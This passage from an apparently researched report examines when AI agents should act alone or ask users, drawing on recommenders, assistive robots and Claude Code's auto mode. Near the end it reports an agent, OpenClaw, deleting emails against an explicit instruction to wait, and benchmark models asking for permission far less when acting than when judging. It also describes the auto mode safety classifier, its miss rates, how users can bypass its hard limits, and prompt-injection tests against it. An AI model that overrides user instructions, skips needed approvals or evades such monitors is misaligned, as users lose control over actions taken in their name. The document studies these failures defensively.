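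These results are encouraging for exploration, but the trade-off is specific to recommendation. A thousand people can each waste ten seconds on a new video, and if it is good, millions can enjoy it. If Paul's assistant buys a nonrefundable ticket to see how he reacts, he may lose 500 times as much as he would by answering a question, and what the assistant learns is useful mainly to Paul. A better parallel would be for the assistant to explore through suggestions, occasionally showing Paul a kind of fare he has never considered and letting him choose.

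### From recommending a fare to buying it

The warnings from this research apply to delegated actions more readily than the methods do. People will be inconsistent, impulsive and open to influence however software uses their answers, but the methods were developed for settings where mistakes do little harm.

A user can ignore a bad recommendation. Suppose a page shows ten films and each has an independent 30% chance of appealing to Ingrid. She then has a 97% chance of liking at least one, so the page usually succeeds even though most of its choices are wrong. An assistant that bought tickets with the same confidence would be wrong seven times out of ten. Because a recommendation leaves the decision to the user, recommender methods suit an assistant that is choosing which fares to show, but they give much less support for letting it pay for one.

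Recommenders also need only put items in the right order. MovieLens overestimated the ratings in Chen and colleagues' study by 0.51 stars on average, but subtracting half a star from every prediction wouldn't change the order of any list. The same error would make an agent that acts above a fixed threshold act too often. Films that MovieLens predicted would get five stars received 3.8 on average, less than the 4.0 for those it predicted would get four and a half. An assistant that bought cinema tickets only for films with five-star predictions would therefore have chosen worse films on average than one that also accepted four and a half. The members' own guesses were much better calibrated, with films they expected to give five stars averaging 4.5. The trained models ordered films almost as well as the members did but had larger errors in their predicted ratings, so a developer who tested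 only the order would miss the errors that matter when an agent acts alone.

Recommender systems also collect data faster than an assistant would. New MovieLens members had typically rated about 100 films by the time they made a guess, and a TikTok user can react to 200 videos in an evening. If Paul books one fare a week, his assistant will need about two years to see 100 decisions. Rapid personalization on TikTok is therefore weak evidence of how soon an assistant could learn his limits.

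The last difference is what counts as success. Removing 88% of unwanted videos is an excellent result for a button. But if Paul banned nonrefundable fares, the same reduction would cut the assistant's purchases of them from 25 a year to three, and those three would still be as bad for him as being asked 1,500 questions.

Platforms mostly judge changes by averages, and Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change overall may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* applies conformal risk control, a statistical method for keeping an average rate of bad outcomes below a chosen limit, to unwanted recommendations. The method suits an agent better than ranking does because it sets a threshold. However, an average can hide large differences between users. If 95% of users had no unwanted purchases and a fifth of the other users' purchases were unwanted, the overall rate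 would be 1%. A developer would have to check separately that the rate stays below the limit for cautious users like Paul.

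## Evidence from assistive robots

An assistive robot has to act, whereas a recommender leaves the last step to its user. Powered wheelchairs, robotic arms and feeding robots move around people who may be unable to push them away, so each needs a rule for how much of a movement to take over. Engineers use the term "shared autonomy" for a user and a machine steering the same device together. Researchers have tested different amounts of help with the intended users of these devices, so robotics provides more direct evidence than recommendation does about whether an agent can adjust its deference to each user.

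### Blending the user's command with the robot's

A robotic hand can move in three directions and turn in three more, which is hard to control with a joystick. The robot can help by guessing what the user is reaching for and adding its own movement to theirs. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat this as a blend of two commands and show that several existing techniques fit the description:

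movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the user's command, P is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it has inferred, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 to 1. Suppose the user pushes the robot's hand straight ahead at 10 cm a second, and the robot would move it right, towards a cup, at the same speed. If α is 0.3, the hand moves 7 cm ahead and 3 cm to the right each second. If α is 0.8, it moves 2 cm ahead and 8 cm to the right.

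The robot's share of control, α, usually depends on its confidence in the goal. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), an earlier study by the same researchers, defined confidence as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the object the robot predicts the user wants and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.5 at 20 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. In a "timid" mode, α rose with confidence up to a ceiling, so the user never lost control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over as soon as confidence passed a minimum, much as an assistant acts alone above its upper threshold.

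Eight students used both the aggressive and timid modes to reach for the farther of two objects. The robot headed for the correct object in half the tasks and first headed for the nearer, wrong one in the other half. All the students preferred aggressive help when the task was hard and the robot was right, and they clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. When the task was easy and the robot was right, opinions split. Some students chose the timid mode, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

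Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer on average, mainly because it did so badly when the robot was wrong. The researchers made the robot wrong half the time, so that average is a poor guide to how aggressive help would do with a robot that is usually right. But the students also said that they stopped trusting the aggressive mode once they had seen the robot make a mistake, and that they couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right.

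The 2013 paper concludes that α should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user, but the formula does not show how to calculate α from what a user stands to lose. According to *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), designers have set α by many rules of thumb, based on factors such as how smooth the movement is and how reliable the operator is. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) adds that users often lose control when the robot is highly confident, and that it is hard to find a rule that makes the robot neither too timid nor too aggressive.

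More recently, *BlenDAgger* (2026) used blending to let people correct a robot while it learns a task. The person's share of control grows when their command differs from the robot's, when the situation is unlike the robot's training data, or when they push the controls harder. A hard push shows how strongly the person objects, which a click on "deny" does not.

The formula itself doesn't transfer to most delegated actions, though, because an assistant can't buy 60% of a ticket. Averaging can fail for movements too. If a wheelchair user steers left around a pillar and the wheelchair steers right, averaging the two commands sends the wheelchair straight into the pillar.

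### Planning for several possible goals

A robot that waits until it is confident about one goal may help too late. If two cups stand side by side, the user's hand may be almost there before the robot can tell which one they want. The alternative is to plan with the uncertainty. The robot gives each goal a probability, updates the probabilities after every command, and chooses the movement with the highest average value:

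value of a movement = sum over all goals of (probability of the goal × value of the movement for that goal)

Suppose the cups are 60 cm ahead, one 20 cm to the left and the other 20 cm to the right. Moving the hand 30 cm forward brings it about 27 cm closer to both, so the robot can help even if the user is equally likely to want either cup. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know whether Paul wants the morning or the evening flight can do the work common to both and leave the payment until last.

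The full version of this method is a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for planning when part of the situation, here the user's goal, is hidden. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* describes work that used such a model to account for how the robot's own actions affect what it infers about the operator. Exact solutions take too much computation for most real tasks, so a common shortcut is to assume that the goal will be revealed after the robot's next step. A robot that plans this way helps with whatever the possible goals have in common, but it never has a reason to ask a question, because its plan assumes the goal will be revealed anyway. An assistant that used this shortcut would need a separate rule for when to ask.

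### Better performance without greater satisfaction

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) tested whether users are always more satisfied with a robot that does the job more quickly and correctly. Over three weeks, ten people with spinal cord injuries and limited use of their arms used a robotic arm to fetch six everyday objects from two shelves. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to control every movement of the hand or to click on an object on a screen and let the arm fetch it.

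The autonomous arm was faster and needed fewer commands. At the end, participants rated the arm's effect on their lives from −3 to +3.

| Area of life | Autonomous arm | Manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The difference in the averages is too small to show that people preferred manual control. With five people in each group, it would be only about 0.6 standard errors. Each participant used only one mode, so none could compare the two. It is more telling that a large gain in speed and ease did not raise ratings. In interviews, participants said the robot's autonomy could help them but that they liked being in charge.

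Participants also seemed to judge the robot's failings more harshly than their own. In the autonomous group, people who needed more clicks were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90), while in the manual group the correlation was −0.30. One unusual person can produce a correlation that strong in a group this small. But if the pattern is real, an assistant that learned Paul's caution from how he shops for himself would underestimate how much he minds its mistakes.

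Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that earlier studies disagreed. One had found aggressive help better, while Kim's team reported in a later article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, that users preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa thought the results differed because some tasks were harder than others, and people value help more when they struggle without it.

Some wheelchair users want a robotic arm to act autonomously mainly as a backup. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, participants were impressed when an arm moved by itself, and none found it intimidating, but they did not want it to do so all the time. One preferred manual control for independence but would let the computer take over on days when they were ill. This suggests giving Ingrid a setting to switch on for a busy week, rather than having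 the assistant estimate one permanent level of deference.

The feeling of control also seems to weaken gradually. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* cites earlier research in which more robotic help improved success and efficiency but reduced people's sense that they were acting. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, people followed a moving target with a cursor that a computer partly steered. Their ratings of their own control began to fall before automation reached 80%, and fell further above 90%. In the paper's example, one participant's own movements strayed further from the target as the computer steered more. A heavily assisted user's commands may therefore be poor evidence of what they would do alone.

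### When control has a value of its own

The act-or-ask rule assumes that a user loses nothing when the agent correctly does something they wanted. These studies suggest otherwise for some people. Let k be what a user loses by not making the decision themselves. Acting alone is then worth pB − (1 − p)L − k, while asking is still worth pB − c, so the agent should act alone only if p exceeds:

1 − (c − k)/L

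Ingrid's threshold is 98% if k is zero. If she values making the decision herself at half the burden of a question, it rises to 99%. If she values it as much as the burden of a question or more, no level of certainty is enough. Someone who enjoys choosing flights that much will want to be asked however accurate the assistant becomes.

An agent that ignored k would mistake this person for someone with a very low risk tolerance, and might refuse to place even a free hold on a hotel room. It would be better to ask, "If you knew you'd approve of the ticket, would you still want me to check with you?" Because the question rules out an unwanted outcome, a "yes" indicates that the user values control or wants to give permission each time.

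### Letting users adjust the help themselves

One way to avoid estimating c, k and L is to let people adjust the robot until they like it. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, did this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. According to Northwestern University's project summary, *Shared Control*, participants told the researchers how to change the function that divided control between the participant and the robotic arm. The researchers did not define a good result, so each person could weigh speed, effort and control as they liked.

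All 17 settled on a setting. People can evidently make this kind of adjustment, although someone may also stop because they are tired of adjusting.

The method would probably work less well for purchases. A person steering a robot arm feels the effect of a new setting within seconds. Ingrid, like the users in a two-week product test, would notice that the assistant was asking fewer questions long before it made an unwanted purchase, so she is likely to set it to ask too rarely. The assistant could correct for this by showing her how the new setting would have changed past decisions, for example by listing 30 purchases it would have made without asking.

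### How autonomy preferences vary in feeding

Robot-assisted feeding involves many small decisions, such as how to spear a piece of fruit, when to bring it to the mouth and at what angle. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), ten people with limited mobility ate with a feeding robot. In one version, participants chose the food and then made all three decisions. In three others, the robot made one of these decisions. Participants also saw each of those three versions with a deliberate error, from which the robot recovered by itself.

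The researchers found no significant difference in preference between the levels of autonomy. Participants may still have had a preference, because a comparison of ten people's paired ratings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as the standard deviation of the differences between their ratings. Another eight people watched videos of an actor using the robot, and their ratings showed no significant differences either.

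The six participants with more severe mobility limitations scored significantly higher on questions about autonomy than the other four. One of the six, who had a high spinal cord injury, wanted to give a single command and leave everything except the speed to the robot. A participant with milder limitations also favoured autonomy for most things, but suggested that the robot ask how to proceed after it failed to pick something up.

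These differences need not reflect risk tolerance. Some participants gave commands by sipping and puffing on a tube or pressing a button with their head, so each decision took more effort. In the act-or-ask rule, they may have had a higher c and the same L. An assistant faces the same ambiguity with a user who types slowly or relies on a screen reader. It should make questions easier to answer, if it can, before concluding that the user wants fewer of them.

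Participants said they would tolerate errors in picking up food about 30% of the time and errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. By the act-or-ask rule, the first figure would mean that dropping a piece of fruit is about three times as bad as having to answer a question. Such a high tolerance makes sense when the robot can try again. An agent cannot infer from it how often the same person would accept an unwanted purchase.

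Participants also rated voice control higher when they ate alone and a touch-screen or button interface higher when they ate with a caregiver. One said that talking to the robot interrupted the conversation. This suggests that c depends on how the assistant asks. During dinner, for example, it could send Paul a silent notification instead of speaking to him. The study doesn't show whether company changes how much autonomy people want, because the robot was fully autonomous in the part that varied company, and everyone ate alone in the part that varied autonomy.

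### Weighing a question against the user's workload

In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) built a feeding robot that predicts how much work a question will be for the user. To collect data, they had people answer a robot's questions online for about an hour and a half, often while doing another task. Participants rated the mental demand, time pressure and effort of each question. They included 14 people with limited mobility, 89 people without it, and three occupational therapists who simulated it.

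From these ratings the researchers trained a model that predicts workload from the type, difficulty and timing of recent questions. The robot has six ways to pick up food and estimates how likely each is to succeed, with a margin of uncertainty. It asks when:

highest plausible success of the second-best way − lowest plausible success of the best way > w × predicted workload

The number w sets how heavily workload counts. Suppose the robot estimates that its best method for a banana slice has an 80% chance of success, but the true chance could be as low as 65%. It estimates 60% for another method, but the true chance could be as high as 85%. The left side is then 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20, so if the weighted workload is below 0.20, the robot asks the user. With a familiar food the margins shrink, the difference usually becomes negative, and the robot acts alone.

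Banerjee and colleagues tested the robot with 19 people, only one of whom had limited mobility. Three versions of the robot fed each person banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The selective version mostly asked about the banana and acted alone on the other two foods. Its success was 26% higher than that of the version that never asked, and it increased workload by 47% less than the version that always asked.

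The results for personalisation are less encouraging. The researchers also ran simulations with workload models trained on different groups of people.

| Version of the robot | Share of foods it asked about | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 0.29 |
| Selective, trained on people with limited mobility and therapists | 33% | 0.34 |
| Selective, trained on everyone | 67% | 0.50 |
| Selective, trained on people without limitations | 87% | 0.67 |
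| Always asks | 100% | 0.73 |

The average workload was 0.40 for people with limited mobility and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. That gap is about a seventh of the standard deviation within either group, yet switching from one group's model to the other's cut the share of foods the robot asked about from 87% to 33% and halved its success. The simulation used two foods and three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The selective robot scored about the same as the one that always asked on the researchers' combined measure of success and workload.

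The one participant with limited mobility in the live test, a 46-year-old with multiple sclerosis, reported a low workload with every version. The researchers suggest that this person was used to asking for help in daily life. A robot that relied on the group average would have asked this user too few questions. An assistant that guesses a new user's preferences from their age has the same problem.

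Workload that builds up with each question is also a problem for delegated actions. If several questions in a row raise c from 1 to 2, Ingrid's threshold falls from 98% to 96%. The assistant would then buy a ticket in the evening that it would have asked about in the morning, only because it had already asked so many questions. If a decision can wait, the assistant should hold the question until the next day.

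The robot's questions also differ from approval prompts because the robot asks for a fact, such as how to pick up a banana, and assumes that the user knows the best method. Every failed bite counts the same, whereas an assistant's mistakes range from a wasted bus fare to a deleted folder.

### Asking when several options remain

Some robots plan with a language model, whose scores for possible next steps can be badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) addresses this with conformal prediction, which turns the scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the robot asks the user to choose.

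Suppose a developer wants Paul's assistant to leave out the right action for at most 2% of requests:

1. The developer collects 99 earlier requests with known right answers and notes the score that the model gave each right answer.
2. The developer ranks these scores from highest to lowest and takes the 98th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.15.
3. For each new request, the assistant keeps every option that scores at least 0.15.

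If the model scores three hotels at 0.52, 0.31 and 0.06, the first two remain and the assistant asks which one Paul meant. If the scores are 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, it goes ahead with the first.

The guarantee assumes that the new request is like the old ones. Its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only the last two places are below the cut-off, so the right answer has a 2% chance of falling below it. The guarantee holds even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. If the model often gives right answers low scores, the cut-off falls, so more options remain and the assistant asks more often.

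A stricter guarantee requires more data. A 2% limit requires at least 49 earlier requests, and a 0.2% limit requires 499. With fewer, the guarantee holds only if every option stays in the set, so the assistant always asks.

The guarantee limits the average error rate across all the requests it covers, which usually come from many users. As with average limits on unwanted recommendations, it can hold even if people with unusual wishes get far more errors than others. It therefore doesn't limit the error rate for Paul's requests alone. To guarantee Paul an error rate of at most 0.2%, the developer would need 499 of his requests, which would take more than nine years to collect at one a week. Grouping similar users would take less time, but the guarantee would then apply to the average across the group.

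The average also includes requests where the assistant asks the user to choose. Suppose that in 60% of cases the assistant has only one option left and acts without asking, and that in the rest users always notice when the right option is missing from the list. All the uncorrected errors then fall within that 60%, so a 2% overall error rate means 3.3% of the actions taken without asking are wrong. That is above Ingrid's limit even though the guarantee holds.

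Even when only one hotel remains in the set, the assistant may still need Paul's permission to pay for it.

### Robots that model attitudes to risk

The methods so far estimate a person's goal, workload or wish for control, but not how they respond to risk. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) argue in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* that robots need to model this response to anticipate what their human partners will do. Their example is a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100.

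Many robots use the "noisily rational" model of human error, which inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes too. If value is measured in dollars, the probability of choosing the certain $100 is:

1/(1 + e^(4β))

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better option, and 4 is the difference between the averages. The probability of taking the $100 is 50% when β is zero and lower for any positive β, so the model can never predict that most people will take it, however much data the robot has.

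Kwon and colleagues instead use cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With typical values for these effects, an 80% chance counts as about 61%, and the gamble is worth roughly three-quarters as much as the certain $100. In the researchers' user studies, this model predicted people's risky choices more accurately than the noisily rational model did.

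A robot that shares a workspace with someone only needs to predict what they will do, but an assistant that acts for Ingrid must also decide which parts of her behaviour to copy. With the same typical values, she would treat a 1% chance of a loss as about 4%, so she might refuse tickets that she would accept if she had a better feel for the odds. Kwon and colleagues call such choices suboptimal. But giving up $4 on average to avoid a one-in-five chance of getting nothing is hardly a mistake, and Clatterbuck and colleagues treat aversion to risk as an attitude that people can reasonably hold.

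For this reason, Ingrid's assistant should not automatically follow the model that best predicts her clicks. The assistant could tell her that about one such ticket in 100 turns out to be unwanted and ask whether she wants to approve each one herself. If she says yes, it should ask her each time.

### Small studies and fixed safety limits

Banerjee and colleagues note that studies of assistive robots typically have about six participants with disabilities, because recruitment is hard and each person may need their own equipment. *Beyond Cybathlon* describes a control scheme for a four-legged robot that assists people with limited mobility. The developers designed it closely with one expert user and don't yet know whether it will suit anyone else. Studies of this size can show that people differ and that some value control for its own sake, but they are too small to set starting assumptions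 for millions of users of a software agent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' approach to safety may transfer better, because it doesn't depend on estimating anyone's preferences. They gave the feeding robot a protected zone around the user's face, made it stop if the fork touched anything on the way to the face, and had an operator ready to halt it. These safeguards stayed on at every level of autonomy. Even the fast setting slowed the arm to a quarter of its usual speed as it approached the face, so users who wanted a quicker meal got the extra speed mostly away from the face, where a collision would do less harm.

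*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* describes a related design that overrides the user only when their command would lead to an unsafe state. This rule works for a robot arm because its sensors can measure distance and force. An email assistant has no comparable way to detect harm, because a message that ruins a friendship can look much like a harmless one.

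## Limits that do not depend on the user, and whether agents keep to them

Users of the feeding robot could choose its speed but could not turn off its safeguards. A software agent likewise needs to adapt some behaviors to each user and keep others the same for everyone. Which behaviors it adapts should depend on whether an agent ought to copy its user's risk tolerance at all.

### Copying the user's attitude or fixing it

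Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. A proxy represents its user, as a personal assistant or a lawyer does, and should take the risks the user would take. A tool exists to get good results, so its developer can set its attitude to risk or offer a few options.

The strongest argument for a proxy is that people can care about the risks someone takes for them as well as about the result. Suppose a financial adviser stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet, and it pays off. The client still has a fair complaint if they didn't want anybody gambling with the savings. Overriding that client's wishes for their own good would be paternalistic. A proxy should also give other people an accurate impression of its user. If Paul's assistant writes bolder emails than he would, his colleagues will misjudge him.

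The strongest argument for a tool is that people's attitudes to risk can defeat their own aims. Someone who always chooses the safest investment will very probably retire with less than someone who accepts some risk. Advisers therefore often offer a limited menu of portfolios. On one menu from the broker Charles Schwab, the maximum loss in a simulation of past markets was 14.0% for the conservative portfolio and 44.4% for the aggressive one. The menu had no portfolio made up entirely of shares. Some attitudes to risk are also unacceptable in anyone. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

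The speeding driver is a stronger argument for limits than the timid saver because other people could get hurt. Suppose sending a confidential file to the wrong person would be 50 times as bad for Ingrid as being asked a question, but 5,000 times as bad for the client whose file it is. Her own threshold for sending it without asking is 98%, but it rises to 99.98% if the assistant counts the client's loss too. The assistant couldn't learn the second figure from any amount of data about Ingrid, because her choices show only what she minds. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite an argument by the philosopher Lara Buchak that someone who decides for several people, or for a person whose attitude is unknown, should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

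An assistant acts most directly as its user's proxy when it writes to other people, but those people may then bear much of the risk. It can copy Paul's tone and his willingness to ask for favours, but his boldness doesn't entitle it to put a client's secrets at risk.

Responsibility for losses depends partly on who supervises the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two 2016 crashes. They assume that the person in a Tesla was told to watch the car and take over if necessary, so it could make sense to hold that person accountable. The person in a Google self-driving car could not supervise it, and Google's engineers monitored its performance, so Google was at least partly responsible. By the same reasoning, Paul supervises an assistant that asks him about every purchase, while the developer keeps more of the responsibility if the assistant relies on the developer's settings. But if Paul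 has stopped reading the prompts, they shift blame to him without protecting him from losses.

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements developers can choose from, ranging from full deference to the user's attitude to risk to a single attitude fixed for everyone. In the second, "deference with guardrails", the agent adopts the user's attitude except where it is unreasonable. This seems the best starting point for delegated actions, because it respects Ingrid's and Paul's different views about their own money and still protects everyone else. The developer then has to decide what the guardrails are.

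### How auto mode judges an action

The main practical alternative to learning each user's tolerance is to judge everyone's actions by one standard. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, a second language model that reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each action goes through a fixed order of checks:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or their organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule lets the action through.
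2. It allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task.

There are exceptions at each step. Claude Code suspends "allow" rules broad enough to let any code run, such as one that permits all Python scripts. No "allow" rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's whole home folder.

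The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent is attempting. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain hostile instructions. In testing, a version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions users had plainly requested.

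In the original design, the review has two stages. First, a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking either allows or flags the action. If the action is flagged, the classifier reviews it again, this time reasoning before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second stage raised the share of unwanted actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

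The classifier's own rules have four levels, which Anthropic describes in its configuration guide:

| Level | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Sending private code or passwords to an outside site | Blocks the action whatever the user says in the conversation |
| Soft deny | Overwriting the saved history of a shared project | Blocks the action unless an exception or a specific request covers it |
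| Allow | Installing software that the project already lists | Overrides a soft deny |
| Specific request | "Force-push this branch", which asks for the history of one branch to be overwritten | Overrides a soft deny for that action |

A vague request such as "clean up the repo" does not count as a specific request. An approval normally covers one action, so the user must approve the next one separately or write a standing exception.

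Users can get around the hard limits by leaving auto mode or running a blocked command by hand. They can also replace the built-in hard-deny list in their own settings, which removes the rule against sending data outside, though they can't remove limits set by their organisation. So although the hard limits don't depend on what the agent has learned about a user or on what the user says during a task, many of them depend on the user's settings.

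After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work. Users can't change these limits. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce 20 mistaken blocks, so a session that reaches 20 quickly probably has a specific cause. Anthropic says the cause is usually that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

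### What one standard gains and what it misses

A classifier shared by all users has no cold start, so Sofia gets the same protection in her first session as Paul does after a year. It also does not learn from careless clicks. In the trial with planted commands, it caught far more of them than the testers did, and its catch rate stayed the same in long sessions.

A developer can also test one classifier on many more dangerous actions than any single user will encounter. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then strengthened the classifier against the ones it missed, which lowered its miss rate from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

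A common limit also suits attacks, because users don't disagree about them. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Even if Ingrid is relaxed about fares, she doesn't want an attacker to choose them. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. By the rule of three, 720 independent failures would put the success rate below about 0.4%, but ten attempts at the same attack are not independent.

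A common standard ignores differences in what people stand to lose. Auto mode allows edits inside the project folder partly because programmers can usually undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier copies of files. Someone who doesn't use version control has more to lose from the same edit. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, which suits Ingrid better than someone who enjoys making the decisions. Users can write their own "ask" rules, but most leave the default settings alone.

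The two-stage review also has a built-in risk tolerance. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. For every 1,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 81 mistaken blocks but lets through an extra 0.1 dangerous actions. It is worthwhile for anyone who considers a dangerous action less than about 780 times as bad as a mistaken block. Anyone who considers it worse than that would be better off with only the stricter first stage.

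Anthropic acknowledges that whether the 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. It is a big improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, and arguably a step backwards for someone who read every prompt carefully. But careful reading takes effort. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those. Then even a person who never makes a mistake gains from approving every action by hand only if a dangerous action is more than about 5,900 times as bad as having to review a prompt. This fits Anthropic's advice that users should personally review high-stakes changes to systems their customers rely on.

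### Personal tolerance inside common limits

A developer could combine the two approaches by giving each kind of action a common minimum level of certainty and letting the agent act alone only when:

probability that the user wants the action > the higher of the common minimum and the user's own threshold

Paul could then be stricter than the common limit, but Ingrid could not be looser. For some actions the common limit would be "always ask" or "never", and nothing the agent learned about its user would change it. The table assumes that, for both fares and emails, Ingrid's own threshold is 98% and Paul's is 99.8%.

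| Action | Common limit | Agent is 99% sure | Agent is 99.7% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a fare with the user's money | None | Buys for Ingrid, asks Paul | Buys for Ingrid, asks Paul |
| Email a client | At least 99.5% | Asks both | Sends for Ingrid, asks Paul |
| Make a large bank transfer | Always ask | Asks both | Asks both |
| Send passwords to an unknown site | Never | Refuses | Refuses |

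Harm to other people is the clearest reason for a limit that applies to every user. Another is that the agent can't collect enough evidence about the user. In the earlier example, Paul would have needed more than a thousand years to show that his assistant could safely make large transfers alone. The limit on transfers implies only that the assistant can't know Paul's wishes well enough to act without asking, not that he is wrong about his own money.

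The strongest objection to permanent limits is that they can be paternalistic when only the user would bear the loss. Ingrid, for example, may understand the risk and still want her assistant to make large investments without asking. She should be able to lift such a limit by changing a setting that states the possible loss, but the agent should never lift it because she has clicked "allow" many times. Limits that protect other people shouldn't have such a setting.

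Claude Code already uses a similar procedure for one kind of personal information. It can read the commands from a user's recent sessions and draft a description of the systems that the classifier should trust. The draft takes effect only if the user accepts it. An assistant could likewise ask Paul, "You've approved your last 40 train tickets. Shall I buy the ones under $50 without asking?" Paul would see the inference before the assistant acted on it.

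### An instruction to wait that got lost

A limit protects the user only if the agent keeps to it. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an agent called OpenClaw had deleted emails against her instructions. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). TechBriefly puts the number deleted at more than 200, while the AI Incident Database entry *Summer Yue* describes the agent only as having "attempted to delete" emails.

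The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue calls moving it to her full inbox a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. The larger inbox seems to have triggered compaction, and the summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

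The test inbox had given Yue good evidence of how the agent would handle a small inbox, but very little of how it would handle a large one. Similarly, an assistant's clean record on short tasks is weak evidence of how it will handle a long one. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent promised Yue after the incident that it wouldn't happen again, but a promise in the conversation could disappear in the same way as the original instruction.

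Auto mode shares this weakness. Its classifier treats "don't push" or "wait until I review" as a reason to block an action, but it finds such limits by rereading the conversation each time. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them and recommends a "deny" rule for a firm guarantee, because Claude Code stores those rules outside the conversation. Stored rules can still have gaps. For example, a rule that matches commands beginning with "git push" misses the same operation when an option appears between those two words. Restricting the agent's access is safer where the task allows it. An agent that only needs to suggest deletions could have read-only access to the mailbox.

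### Judging an action and carrying out a task

Pochampally used DelegationBench to compare models' judgments about actions with their behavior. Ten models judged 156 scenarios five times each. Each scenario gave an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chose to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then received 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and no proposed action.

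Every model asked the user less often when it had to do the task than when it only judged what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 40.0% and 6.7%. Flash-Lite also agreed with the human labellers more than any other model did, so a developer who chose a model by its judgments would have picked the one that asked least when it acted.

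The comparison doesn't explain the drop. In the tasks, the models had to work out the action themselves and answer in a different format, and the prompt didn't mention permission. Any of these differences could matter. Changing only the format of the question, without giving the models a task, changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points.

When Pochampally gave three of the models a written rule that determined the right answer, their accuracy was 97.3% to 100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. All six errors were needless questions. The cases were short and artificial, and the models had just been given the rule, so the results don't show how well a model would follow it hours later. They do suggest that an agent should store what it learns as a specific rule, such as "Ask before any purchase over $50", rather than a description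 like "Paul is cautious", which leaves the model to work out what caution requires.

A user's permission also has to answer the question the model asked. When a model asked a simple permission question, it acted on a plain "yes" 97.5% of the time. When it asked about timing, it acted on the same reply only 33.3% of the time, because "yes" didn't specify when to act.

### How often agents exceed their authority

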